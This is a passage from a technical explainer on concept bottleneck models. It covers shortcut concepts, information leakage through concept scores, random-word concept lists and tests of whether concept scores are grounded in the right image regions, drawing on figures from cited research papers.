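The number of concept labels needed to break such ties depends on the architecture. If A and B have separate, disentangled detectors, the only shortcut in the scan example is to invert both, and one labelled patient rules it out. If the detectors can mix the signs, 16 maps give the right scans for every patient, and ruling out the 15 wrong ones takes labels for all four combinations of A and B.

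A second task can help too. If the clinic also needs to know whether both signs are present, the inverted model will wrongly predict that a healthy patient has both and be penalised. In a digit experiment, Marconato and colleagues found that models that learned addition alone had concept F1 scores of about zero, and models that learned multiplication alone scored between 38% and 78%. Models that learned both scored at least 98%.

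On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, a model trained without concept labels reached an average F1 score of 71% for its driving decisions but only 39% for its concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to about 61% and lowered the decision score to 68%. The labels did not fix the concepts for left turns, because annotators had marked many of those concepts as absent when they were present.

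### When the model also learns the rule

A standard CBM also learns its rule from data, which allows many more shortcuts. For the task of deciding whether two digits from 0 to 4 have an odd sum, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed in advance and about 100,000 if the model learns it along with the concepts.

They also prove that under four conditions, every model that fits the data as well as possible has both the intended concepts and the intended rule:

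1. The input fully determines the true concept values.
2. The concept values fully determine the answer.
3. The label predictor never gains confidence by hedging between two sets of concept values that lead to different answers.
4. No fixed combination of a wrong concept map and a rule, or of a right concept map and a wrong rule, fits all the training data.

In the digit tasks where this guarantee applied, most of the models did learn good concepts and rules. But the guarantee depends mostly on the fourth condition, and checking that condition requires knowing the true concepts and which combinations of them the data contain. The second condition is doubtful for the knee data, because Koh and colleagues dropped eight signs, so two knees with the same ten remaining signs might deserve different grades.

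The theorem also defines "intended concepts" loosely. A model can reorder or relabel them as long as the rule compensates, so the model that inverts both signs in the scan example would count as having learned them. This makes sense if people name the concepts after training, since they could call the inverted score "A absent", but it doesn't help if a doctor's screen already labels the score "A".

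Full concept labels can fix the concept predictor, Bortolotti and colleagues note, but they don't fix the rule when concepts are strongly correlated. Take the first 100 X-rays again, and suppose that the knees with both signs have grade 2 and those with neither have grade 0. Even with perfect concept scores, the label predictor could learn any of these rules:

- grade = 2 × spurs
- grade = 2 × narrowing
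- grade = spurs + narrowing

All three fit every training film. For a new knee with narrowing alone, they give grades of 0, 2 and 1. A radiologist could say which is closest to the grading scale, but the 100 films don't contain enough information to tell.

Bortolotti and colleagues showed how much this can matter by training a CBM on the odd-sum task with even-odd pairs missing, the example from the first section. Without concept labels, its F1 score on the missing pairs was 0.01. With full concept labels, it scored 0.97 on the kinds of pair it had trained on and 0.40 on the missing kind. The score on the missing pairs rose to 0.97 only when the researchers also trained the label predictor directly on true digits. Even then, the learned rule scored 0.69 on those pairs when given the true digits, and this score varied widely between runs.

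### Equally accurate models with different rules

The counting arguments show that different models can fit the same data, but not whether a developer would encounter them with real images. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to produce such models deliberately in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*. Statisticians call the set of models that perform about as well as a good reference model its Rashomon set. Feng's team trained ten CBMs together on each of five image datasets, with a penalty for giving similar concept scores, and kept each model's concept and answer accuracy within about 1.5 percentage points of the reference.

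For each of the ten models, the researchers listed the ten concepts that contributed most to its answers. The combined list had 59 different concepts for a set of animal photographs and 63 for the birds in CUB. It would have had ten if all the models had relied on the same concepts.

The models recognised beavers in different ways. One relied mostly on what beavers lack, such as stripes and the ability to fly. Another gave weight to chewing teeth and small size, but counted strength as evidence against a beaver. A third relied mainly on the absence of hands and also used "jungle", which Feng and colleagues classify as spurious. The models used these different rules even though they all predicted the animal's concepts correctly. A rule based on the absence of stripes and flight may work for the animals in the dataset but fail once another animal with neither is added.

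The experiment shows that such models exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them, because it rewarded differences during training. A comparison in the same paper gives better evidence about ordinary training. The researchers trained ordinary CBMs from different random starting points, without rewarding differences, and the combined lists still had 43 concepts for the animals and 51 for the birds. Some of this variety may be harmless, since two models can rely on different concepts that mean nearly the same thing.

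Feng and colleagues see the variety as an advantage, because a specialist can choose the model whose reasons make most sense. On a dataset of faces, for example, ten models with comparable accuracy differed in how evenly they treated two groups. The gap between the groups in how often a model recognised a positive case ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. The choice is useful, but the knowledge needed to make it comes from the specialist rather than from training. Feng and colleagues also warn that developers could cherry-pick a model that merely looks good.

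### How concepts can speed up learning

There are mathematical arguments in favour of CBMs as well. Koh and colleagues compare an independent CBM with a model that goes straight from input to answer, in a simple setting where both use linear regression. The input consists of d numbers and there are k concepts. The random noise in the concepts has variance varC, and the noise in the answer has variance varY. A model's excess error is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples grows without limit,

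(excess error of the CBM) / (excess error of the direct model) ≤ ((k/d) · varY + varC) / (varY + varC)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers, varY = 1 and varC = 0.1, the right-hand side is (0.01 + 0.1) / 1.1 = 0.1, so the CBM's excess error is at most a tenth of the direct model's.

The CBM's advantage comes from separating the two kinds of noise. In linear regression, excess error is roughly the number of coefficients times the noise variance, divided by the number of examples. With 100,000 examples, the direct model estimates 1,000 coefficients with both kinds of noise present, so its excess error is about 1,000 × 1.1 / 100,000 = 0.011. The CBM also has to learn how the 1,000 inputs relate to the concepts, but only the small concept noise affects that step, which adds 0.001. It then estimates ten coefficients relating the concepts to the answer, which adds at most another 0.0001. If the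 two variances were swapped, with varC = 1 and varY = 0.1, the bound would be 0.91 and the CBM might gain almost nothing.

This agrees with the knee experiment, in which a CBM matched the standard network with about a quarter of the data. But the proof has demanding assumptions:

- The inputs follow a normal distribution, with no correlation between the input numbers.
- Every relation is linear, and the models have the correct form.
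- The input affects the answer only through the concepts, so the concept set is complete.
- The two parts of the CBM train on separate datasets, each as large as the direct model's single dataset.
- The concepts are uncorrelated with each other.

The last assumption removes the problem this section began with, because spurs and narrowing would then vary independently and no detector could substitute one for the other. The bound also describes new cases from the same source as the training data. With unlimited data, both excess errors shrink to zero, and the direct model predicts as well as the CBM without using any concepts. So the result is about how fast a model learns a true relation when the data already single out that relation.

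### Which concept sets help

In *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (2024), Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar study which concepts a developer should choose for CBMs built on models such as CLIP, which represent images and text as points in the same space. A concept like "striped" then corresponds to a direction in that space. They assume that the answer for an image is a linear function of its position, and that image positions are spread evenly in all directions.

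Under these assumptions, a small concept set lowers the expected error when training examples are scarce, provided it leaves out little of what determines the answer. Leaving something out does more harm as the number of examples grows. A short, slightly incomplete list of signs may therefore help a developer who has few X-rays but reduce accuracy for one who has many.

Their second theorem concerns misleading cues. In their example, the dogs in the training photographs are outdoors and the cats are indoors. A model based on a single concept avoids bias from the setting only if the concept's direction is perpendicular to the direction for the setting. Ear shape might come close to meeting this condition, but "standing on grass" would not, because it describes the setting. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar argue that human concepts are unlikely to be entangled with misleading cues, because people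 form them from varied experience. That is plausible for everyday concepts, but people can name a misleading cue, such as "chest drain", as easily as a useful one.

Imperfect detectors can also distort the rule. If the noise in a concept score has as much variance as the concept itself, linear regression tends to give that concept about half its correct weight. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar point out that the weights on the other concepts shift too. For instance, a model with a poor spur detector could learn to rely too heavily on narrowing, even from data where the two signs often occur separately.

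Koh and colleagues argue, less formally, that the background is a weaker cue for a concept than for a species. Many bird species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept appears against more backgrounds than any one species does. This makes the background shortcut harder to learn but does not remove it, because a network that can infer the species from the background can still output the right concept labels.

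### Predicting and causing

A concept can be a good predictor without being a cause, as in Koh and colleagues' example of swelling and osteoarthritis. Suppose that 90 of 100 patients with severe osteoarthritis have a swollen knee, and so do 10 of 100 patients with a mild form. A model that predicts "severe" for every swollen knee and "mild" for the rest correctly classifies 180 of the 200 patients, or 90%. Then a new drug halves the number of swollen knees in both groups without affecting the disease. The model now correctly classifies only 45 of the severe cases and 95 of the mild ones, so its accuracy drops to 70% even though it still detects swelling perfectly.

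*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a design meant to also answer questions such as what treating swelling would do to a patient's osteoarthritis. Changing the swelling score in a standard CBM does not show this. The paper criticises standard CBMs for treating every concept as a direct cause of the answer. If a model bases a diagnosis of lung cancer on both smoking and coughing, a reader might conclude that a cough remedy would reduce the risk of cancer. The proposed model arranges the concepts and the answer in a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. It predicts the causes at the start of the graph from the image, then computes each further variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes. In a correct graph, arrows would run from smoking to cancer and from cancer to coughing, so changing the value for smoking would change the prediction for cancer, but changing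 the value for coughing would not.

For this to work, the developer needs labels for every variable and a correct graph without loops. Data alone usually cannot supply the graph. The figures for the 200 patients fit "osteoarthritis causes swelling" and "swelling causes osteoarthritis" equally well. The paper's automated method first uses an algorithm to find the arrows that the data can determine. It then gives a language model relevant documents, asks it about each remaining link ten times, and keeps the most common answer. A language model can also propose the concepts, and an image-text model can label them. If these models make the same error about the disease, the graph will contain that error.

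Good predictions would not reveal such a mistake. A separate network sets the weights in each sum for every image, and the paper proves that this lets the model approximate any relation between input and answer, whatever the graph. The model can also bypass the visible causes, since two images with the same ones can get different answers if their weights differ. The paper reports that its model keeps its accuracy and responds better to corrected concepts than standard CBMs do, but it does not claim to recover the true equations that link causes to effects.

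Other researchers impose a structure without calling it causal. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes models in which an expert specifies which concepts may influence each other and which may influence each answer. The network has no other connections of either kind. In a clothing task, for example, the concept "tops" cannot affect the prediction "sneaker". This excludes some absurd rules from the start, but the model still learns the strength of the permitted links from its training data.

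A model with a correct causal graph can still fail after some changes. In the swelling example, the arrow from osteoarthritis to swelling points in the right direction, but the drug weakens the link. A model can account for this only if its graph includes the drug and its data include patients who took it.

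## What the concept scores carry besides the concepts

In most CBMs, the label predictor receives each concept score as an unrounded number rather than a yes or no. Two images that both show a feature can get different scores, and the difference may be unrelated to the feature. Leakage usually arises this way, and it is the main reason to doubt that a CBM's answer depends only on the concepts.

### A score that identifies the species

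Suppose half the photographs in a dataset show crows and half show gulls, and one of the concepts is "has a beak", which is true of every bird. The concept predictor gives each crow a score of 0.9 and each gull 0.8. If a score above 0.5 counts as "yes", the concept prediction is correct on every image. But a label predictor can also identify the species every time by checking whether the score is above 0.85.

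Mutual information can measure the difference. I(A;B) is the number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. With two equally common species, someone who hasn't seen the photograph has 1 bit of uncertainty about the species Y. The true concept C is always "yes", so learning it doesn't reduce that uncertainty, and I(C;Y) = 0. The concept's score Ĉ identifies the species, so I(Ĉ;Y) = 1.

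A score leaks information about the label when I(Ĉ;Y) is greater than I(C;Y). It leaks information about another concept when I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) is greater than I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ). Bone spurs and joint space narrowing often occur together, for example, so even a perfect spur score carries some information about narrowing. The score leaks only if it carries more information about narrowing than the true presence of spurs does.

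### Why training allows it

In joint training, a leak like this can greatly reduce the label penalty while adding very little concept penalty. The usual penalty for a yes-or-no concept that is present is the negative logarithm of its score, which is 0.11 for the crows and 0.22 for the gulls, or 0.16 on average. Koh and colleagues gave concept errors a weight of 0.01 on the bird task, so the two scores would add about 0.0016 to the total penalty. If the label predictor had no other way to tell crows from gulls, its own penalty would be 0.69 per image without the leak, and the leak would remove nearly all of it.

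A larger weight would discourage the leak more strongly but still not prevent it. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the problem is the training objective. The concept penalty rewards a score for containing everything about its concept, but no term in the sum penalises it for containing anything else. The layer has few components, but each can therefore carry information beyond its own concept. In the worst case, they note, one component could encode the entire image and still satisfy the penalty, as long as the concept could be recovered from it.

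Rounding every score to yes or no before the label predictor receives it removes most of this extra information. The crows and gulls both become "yes", so the score no longer distinguishes them. But a rounded score can still leak a little information through its mistakes. Suppose half of all severe knees and half of all mild ones have spurs, and a detector finds every spur in the severe knees but misses two in five in the mild ones. It is correct for 90% of the knees. The rounded score still carries about 0.03 bits of information about severity, even though the actual presence of spurs carries none.

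### How researchers found and measured leakage

Two papers from 2021 drew attention to the problem. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) credits Mahinpei and colleagues with showing that a label predictor can exploit information about the label or about other concepts when it receives unrounded scores. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), Margeloiu and colleagues compared the training schemes and found that joint and sequential training tend to put extra information about the input into the concepts, and that independent training comes closest to what CBMs are supposed to do.

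Galliamov and colleagues also trained four kinds of CBM on the CUB birds, and their figures bear on a question that the 2020 results left open, namely why the jointly trained bird model was more accurate than the others. All four models predicted the concepts equally well, with an accuracy of 95.6%. They differed in how often they named the species correctly:

| Scores that the label predictor receives | Independent training | Joint training |
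|---|---|---|
| Rounded to yes or no | 64.4% | 65.0% |
| Unrounded | 63.9% | 70.8% |

Joint training adds almost nothing when the scores are rounded, and unrounded scores add nothing when the two parts train separately, but together they add about six points. That is the expected result if joint training encodes information about the species in the finer digits of the scores. This leakage may not explain the whole gain. An unrounded score of 0.55 for a half-hidden wing reflects reasonable uncertainty, and a label predictor can learn to account for that uncertainty only if it trains on unrounded scores.

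*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) defines two scores that measure leakage directly. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the label than the true concepts do. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures how much more information the predicted concepts carry about each other than the true concepts do. Both scores require the true concept values. They are also estimates, because a concept's representation is usually continuous and can have many dimensions, as Espinosa Zarlenga notes.

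In a small example, Parisini and colleagues trained models on two yes-or-no concepts and an answer that is "yes" if either concept is present. With rounded scores and independent training, the scores for the first concept clustered near 0 and 1, apart from a group near 0.5 where the model was uncertain. With joint training and a concept weight of 1, the scores formed further clusters that depended on the second concept and the answer. With a weight of 0.01, the distribution of scores looked more like that of the answers than that of the first concept.

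The two measures strongly predicted how models differ in their response when a person corrects their concepts, and did so better than earlier leakage measures. Parisini and colleagues treat this response as the only robust sign that a CBM is interpretable, so the result is their main evidence that the two measures capture something important. They trace leakage to four main causes: too little weight on the concepts in training, concept representations with too much capacity, a label predictor of the wrong form, and an incomplete concept set.

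They illustrate the last cause with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on facts about the rest of the body that the biopsy concepts don't describe. Training then rewards the model for encoding any hint of spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would also overwrite that hint, and the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

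### Robots with known concepts

Leakage is difficult to measure in real data because the concept labels are unreliable. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept models and found that 72 used CUB, whose annotations are noisy and partly missing. The researchers built an artificial alternative from drawings of two invented types of robot, Glorps and Drents. Each robot has nine features, such as a round or square head, and a formula uses these features to give the probability that it is a Glorp. Because the researchers wrote the formula and generated the drawings, they know every true concept and exactly how the concepts determine the label.

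The formula depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat. In one version of the task, the models instead receive as concepts the six foot shapes an annotator would find in the training drawings. The test adds four shapes, and 40% of the test robots have one of them. None of the six foot concepts applies to those robots, so the concept set cannot express whether their feet are pointy.

The researchers compared a standard CBM with three variants. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. It computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent" from the image, and passes a blend of the two to the label predictor. A probabilistic CBM represents each concept as a probability distribution. An energy-based CBM learns the concepts and the label from one shared encoding of the image. On the version with six foot shapes, one training run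 of each gave these leakage scores:

| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The two variants with richer representations leak about twice as much information about the label as the standard CBM. The energy-based model seems to leak the least, but Skirzyński and colleagues explain that it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts, at least until somebody edits a concept. Extra information in the concepts wouldn't improve its predictions because they don't pass through the concepts. A leakage score near zero therefore doesn't establish that a model's answer depends on its concepts.

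The CEM's vectors contained the missing concept. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a probe on the six foot vectors of robots with new foot shapes, for which every foot concept is absent, and it could tell whether the feet were pointy with at least 99% accuracy. A probe trained on the familiar shapes was much less reliable on the new ones, with an accuracy between 30% and 90% over four training runs. The CEM's label predictor, also trained only on familiar shapes, made little use of this information. The model classified about 90% of the robots with familiar feet correctly, but only 71% to 83% of those with new feet.

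Extra information partly made up for the incomplete concept set. With the correct concepts, the standard CBM and the CEM had similar accuracy, at 84.5% and 84.2%. With only the six foot shapes as concepts, the standard CBM fell to 77.6%, while the CEM reached 85.8%. Judging by accuracy alone, a reader would conclude that the CEM had the better concepts, although both models had the same list.

### Penalising the extra information

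Almudévar and colleagues propose adding the missing restriction to training. Their model predicts each score from the true value of its concept, and training penalises the difference between the score and the prediction. For a yes-or-no concept, this penalty pulls the score towards +3 in images that show the concept and towards −3 in all others. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score.

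In the beak example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 correspond to scores of 2.2 and 1.4 on the scale that these models use internally. The penalty pulls both scores towards 3, which shrinks the gap between them, and the noise makes the remaining difference harder to detect. Even if the scores stayed at 2.2 and 1.4, a label predictor that received the noisy values could tell crows from gulls only about 66% of the time, and the score would carry about 0.1 bits of information about the species instead of 1.

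Galliamov and colleagues use a related penalty, which limits how much information the concepts carry about the image. It is less precise, because some of that information is the concept itself. They tested two versions on several kinds of CBM and report substantially lower leakage. Accuracy on the bird images also rose, from 70.8% to about 72.7% for the jointly trained model with unrounded scores, and from 64.4% to about 69% for the independently trained model with rounded scores. An ordinary network with no concepts reached 91.9%.

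Their abstract describes the gains as consistent, but on a set of animal photographs one version of the penalty lowered accuracy in four of the seven models and the other lowered it in three, though never by much more than a point. The improvement on the birds is also hard to attribute to removing leakage, because the largest gain there was in a model whose rounded scores had little room for leakage. The penalty probably helps in some other way, perhaps by making the network less likely to memorise its training images. Still, a developer can add such a penalty without losing much accuracy, at least on these datasets.

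### Concepts written by language models

In many CBMs whose concepts come from a language model, CLIP or a similar model scores how well each concept matches each image. These scores measure similarity rather than whether a feature is present, so no score naturally corresponds to "yes" or "no".

Skirzyński and colleagues tried three such shortcuts on the robots. A standard pipeline of this kind classified 71.9% of the robots correctly using the sensible body-part concepts with labels from CLIP, 72.7% using concepts Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, and 74.2% using single words CLIP ranked. The single words therefore did slightly better than the language model's concepts.

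The researchers then tested whether the answers depended on the concept values or on something finer. They rounded a model's own scores to yes or no and fed them back in the way a person would enter a correction. No concept changed its value, so a model that used only the values would have given the same answers. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots whose scores they replaced:

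| Concepts | Standard or CLIP-based CBM | CEM | Probabilistic CBM | Energy-based CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct concepts, true labels | 0.0 | −16.4 | −15.3 | −11.2 |
| Body parts, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −3.6 | −13.8 | −44.5 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −5.1 | −17.1 | −42.3 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.3 | −17.0 | −40.2 |

Every combination lost accuracy except the standard CBM with true labels, whose label predictor had trained on true yes-or-no values and so had never learned to use anything finer. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the models with automated concepts rely on leakage, and supplying the true concept values lowered accuracy by a similar amount. The loss may overstate the leakage somewhat, because the procedure moves a CLIP-based score to an extreme of its usual range, and a label predictor might do badly on such inputs just because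 they are unfamiliar. For the energy-based model, the replacement also switches the source of the answer from the image to the concepts, so its loss of more than 40 points shows that those concepts were a poor basis for the answer.

The same thing happened with real photographs. On 25 bird species from CUB, a CLIP-based CBM's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 44.5% when it received the attribute values that people had recorded for each image. Some of that drop reflects careless annotation, since a CBM trained on the same annotations reached only 70.6% when given all of them. The result comes from one training run.

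### Random words that work nearly as well

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts in CBMs that recognise 100 kinds of object with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" or with terms from Roman law. The models were still more than 85% accurate with either list. Changing the list made a negligible difference to their accuracy, which should have fallen sharply if the content of the concepts mattered.

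In many recent concept bottleneck models (CBMs), an existing network turns the image into a list of numbers, z. Each concept score is a weighted sum of those numbers, and each class score is a weighted sum of the concept scores. In matrix form, the concept scores are W₁z and the class scores are W₂W₁z. Since W₂W₁ is itself a matrix, each class score is also a weighted sum of the original numbers, and the concepts need not affect the result.

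Suppose, for example, that the network describes each image by two numbers, a and b, and that a is positive for cats and negative for dogs. Two nonsense strings happen to give the scores a + b and a − b. The strings have nothing to do with cats, but their scores add up to 2a, which separates cats from dogs perfectly, so the label predictor learns to add them. A user who inspected the model would see that both strings count in favour of "cat" and that the model is always right.

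Tapli and colleagues propose adding a non-linear step to the concept predictor so that the two matrices no longer merge into one. They say this forces predictions to pass genuinely through the concepts. The step removes the algebraic shortcut, but it cannot rule out leakage in general. The six-point gain from unrounded scores appeared in the bird models that Galliamov and colleagues trained, which have deep, non-linear concept predictors.

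They also suggest checking a concept list before training. For each image, they compare the concepts' CLIP scores and measure how evenly the scores are spread. With a relevant list, a few concepts tend to stand out, while random strings give scores that follow a bell curve. This check takes little computation and can catch a useless list. However, it assumes that a good explanation uses few concepts, and a list of misleading cues such as "chest drain" could easily pass.

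High accuracy is no evidence that a model's scores for "striped" follow stripes, because a linear model with the word "jurisprudentes" in place of "striped" could be about as accurate. The scores may well follow stripes, though, and the random-word result doesn't establish that a model with sensible concepts uses them wrongly.

### Five concepts per prediction

Limiting the number of concepts makes nonsense concepts less useful. In the cat example, a label predictor that may use only one score has either a + b or a − b, and will misclassify any cat for which b has the wrong sign and is large enough. If the list contained a real concept whose score was a, one score would be enough. The same reasoning applies to a real network. If z has 512 numbers, 512 different random strings are generally enough to reconstruct all of them, but five preserve only a small part of what z contains. Five well-chosen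 concepts may preserve most of what matters for one class.

The method by Antonio De Santis and colleagues, reported by MIT News, uses a limit of this kind, set at five concepts to keep out unwanted information and keep the explanations short. The researchers first use a sparse autoencoder to find the features that an existing image model has learned for its task. The autoencoder is a network that re-expresses the image model's internal values as a small number of active features. A language model that accepts images then describes each feature in words and marks which training images show it. The researchers use those marks to train a concept layer, which they insert into the original model.

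Limiting the model to five concepts leaves a person little to read, but if the model can choose a different five for each image, the choice itself can carry a lot of information. There are about 75 million ways to choose five concepts from a list of 100, so the choice can carry about 26 bits, and telling 200 bird species apart takes fewer than 8. The scores of the chosen concepts can carry more. The MIT News article doesn't mention a test with random words, and it describes leakage as a problem the researchers haven't solved. They are considering adding more concept layers to block information that leaks through the first.

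Taking concepts from the model's own features should reduce one cause of leakage, because the concept list is more likely to include the information the model needs for its predictions. But those features include any shortcuts the model has learned. A language model might label one of them "ruler beside the lesion", which would make the shortcut visible, or give it a plausible medical name, which would hide it.

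### Whether some leakage is necessary

Espinosa Zarlenga, who helped develop CEMs, argues that the field is wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Concept sets are almost always incomplete, he says, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every feature a task will need. If accuracy matters, the information these sets leave out has to reach the label predictor somehow.

Each concept's representation has a part that changes when a person edits the concept, and a remainder. He calls leakage benign when it meets two requirements. First, the remainders together, R, must contain the information about the answer that the named concepts lack, or I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). Second, whatever the concept itself contributes to the answer must lie in the editable part. For example, bone wear is not among the knee model's ten concepts. If the leakage were benign, information about bone wear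 would be in the remainder, and the spur score would describe only spurs.

To encourage this, he penalizes wrong answers that the model gives when it has received the true value of every concept. Encoding those concepts again elsewhere then does little to reduce the penalty, so training should push the model to use the remainder for what they leave out. He offers this as a hypothesis about what networks learn most easily, since training cannot easily enforce the second requirement directly.

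Espinosa Zarlenga's main experiment used the CUB birds with only 22 concepts. It compared an independently trained CBM with a model that had the same 22 concepts plus 500 numbers with no names or concept labels. The second model named 73.3% of the birds correctly, against 47.6% for the first, and predicted the concepts almost equally well. To compare how the models used the concepts, he listed the five heaviest weights for each species in both label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, but that fell to 2.0 when he left out the extra penalty. Two ordinary CBMs that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.5.

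This is good evidence against the view that leakage always corrupts the named concepts, but weaker evidence that the second model reasons like the first. Five hundred light weights can outweigh five heavy ones. If the five were each 2 and the 500 were each 0.1, the unnamed numbers would have five times as much total weight. The accuracy figures also imply that the two models disagree on at least a quarter of the birds. Since their concept predictions are about equally good, most of that difference must come from the unnamed numbers.

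Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a user who reads only the concept scores can't fully reconstruct how such a model reached its answer. He replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its concept set is incomplete, and that a partial explanation is still useful. The first part of the reply confuses explaining the bird's true species with explaining the model's answer. A CBM without leakage may be unable to account for the true species, because the 22 concepts don't determine it. But its answer, right or wrong, follows entirely from the 22 scores, and anyone with the weights can check the calculation. In the more accurate model, a user can't tell from the scores whether a given answer rests on the bird's plumage or on the 500 other numbers.

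Those numbers might encode the shape of the tail, or they might encode the background. Espinosa Zarlenga considers shortcuts a legitimate worry but sets them aside because all neural networks are prone to them. That is fair when defending leakage itself, but it concedes a lot if the CBM was chosen because its concepts would keep shortcuts out, since the extra channel is as open to shortcuts as an ordinary network.

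Benign leakage improves accuracy but violates the second condition for expert-like reasoning. The answer no longer rests on the concepts alone, so the developer cannot present them as its full basis. That is probably a good trade for sorting bird photographs. In the biopsy example, though, the model would recommend treatment based partly on unnamed hints that the cancer has spread, when a doctor could order a scan and enter the result as another concept.

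## Whether concept scores depend on the right part of the input

A CBM can give the right value for "black wing" without using the wing. Concept accuracy would not reveal this, so grounding needs separate tests. Researchers trace a score back to the pixels that affect it, check where in the image the score peaks, or hide the relevant part and measure how far the score falls. Most of this work uses the CUB bird dataset because it also records the positions of 15 body parts in each photograph.

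### Maps of the pixels behind a score

A saliency map colours each pixel according to how much it contributes to a score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as the pixel changes. If an image had two pixels and the score were 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, the map would show 3 for the first pixel and 0.1 for the second. Another method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients as the image changes step by step from a blank or noisy picture into the real one.

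In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew such maps for the original kind of bird model. With each of the several methods they used, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training, so pressure from the species labels cannot be the only cause. The evidence is a few example images, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit CBMs.

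*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers and drawing the saliency map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so if the map barely changes, it cannot reflect what the original network learned. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) applies this test to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from a score and divides it among the pixels. After several blocks of the network were randomized, the map still showed the bird's outline. A method with that flaw could make a wing concept seem to depend on the whole bird, regardless of what the model had learned.

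*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result depends on the images. It tests networks trained to name only one of the two objects in a picture, such as a digit and a shape. Some methods highlighted the correct object and produced clearly different maps for a random network. Nobody knows what the correct map would be for an ordinary photograph, so maps are better evidence on images designed for such tests than on photographs of birds.

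### Where the score peaks

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, compute a single score from concept maps. For each bird that has a given feature, they find the highest point on the concept's map and centre a 90-pixel square on it. The concept passes for that image if the annotated body part lies inside the square. They average the results over images and then over concepts.

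Standard CBMs built on eight different image networks passed between 11.7% and 26.2% of the time. These figures may be low partly because the maps came from Grad-CAM++, another saliency method. If Grad-CAM++ puts the peak in the wrong place, even a model that relies on the right part of the image will fail.

Huang and colleagues blame the step where the network averages its features over the whole image before predicting any concept, because this mixes evidence from different parts. Their own model skips the averaging and searches individual positions for learned patterns. Its training also moves the peaks for concepts about the same body part closer together and the peaks for different parts further apart. The model passed the test between 42.4% and 70.5% of the time and named the species slightly more accurately than the standard CBMs. The comparison favours the new model somewhat, because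 its maps come from its own internal values instead of Grad-CAM++ and its training directly shapes where the peaks fall.

A peak on the wing doesn't guarantee that the evidence came from the wing. The later layers of a network combine information from large areas of the input, so a value stored at the wing's position may describe the head.

### Hiding the relevant part

Removing part of an image tests which parts a concept score depends on without using maps, and it works with any model. In one of Huang and colleagues' photographs, a standard CBM gave "gray forehead" a probability of 86.4%, and still gave it 82.7% after they removed the bird's whole head.

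Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) did this systematically in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* They blacked out either the part of the image that a concept describes or the part that an unrelated concept describes, and measured the average change in the concept's score. They used CUB, a set of bird images, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

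| Images and model | Own part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, CBM with automatically generated concepts | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds, CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Scenes, standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Scenes, CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |

In a well-grounded model, hiding the part a concept describes would affect that concept's score much more than hiding another part. On the birds, the two effects are almost equal. Hiding the tail, for example, affects "tail colour" about as much as hiding something else does. Raman and colleagues think the models infer the tail's colour from the body or head. A birder might do the same with a crow whose tail is behind a branch, but she would know she hadn't seen it.

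A black patch also makes the image unlike anything in the training data, so a score may fall because of the patch itself, and the test needs a comparison with other patches. A small fall is hard to interpret when scores are probabilities, because a drop from 0.99 to 0.95 is a drop from 4.6 to 2.9 on the scale the network uses internally. The near equality of the two columns is therefore better evidence than the small size of the changes.

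### What the bird labels can support

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, combined tests of this kind with a check of the labels. CUB's crowdworkers labelled each photograph separately and rated their certainty. Most CBMs instead train on one set of labels per species, decided by majority vote. Saralajew and colleagues found that the two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers were most certain about raised agreement to 84%.

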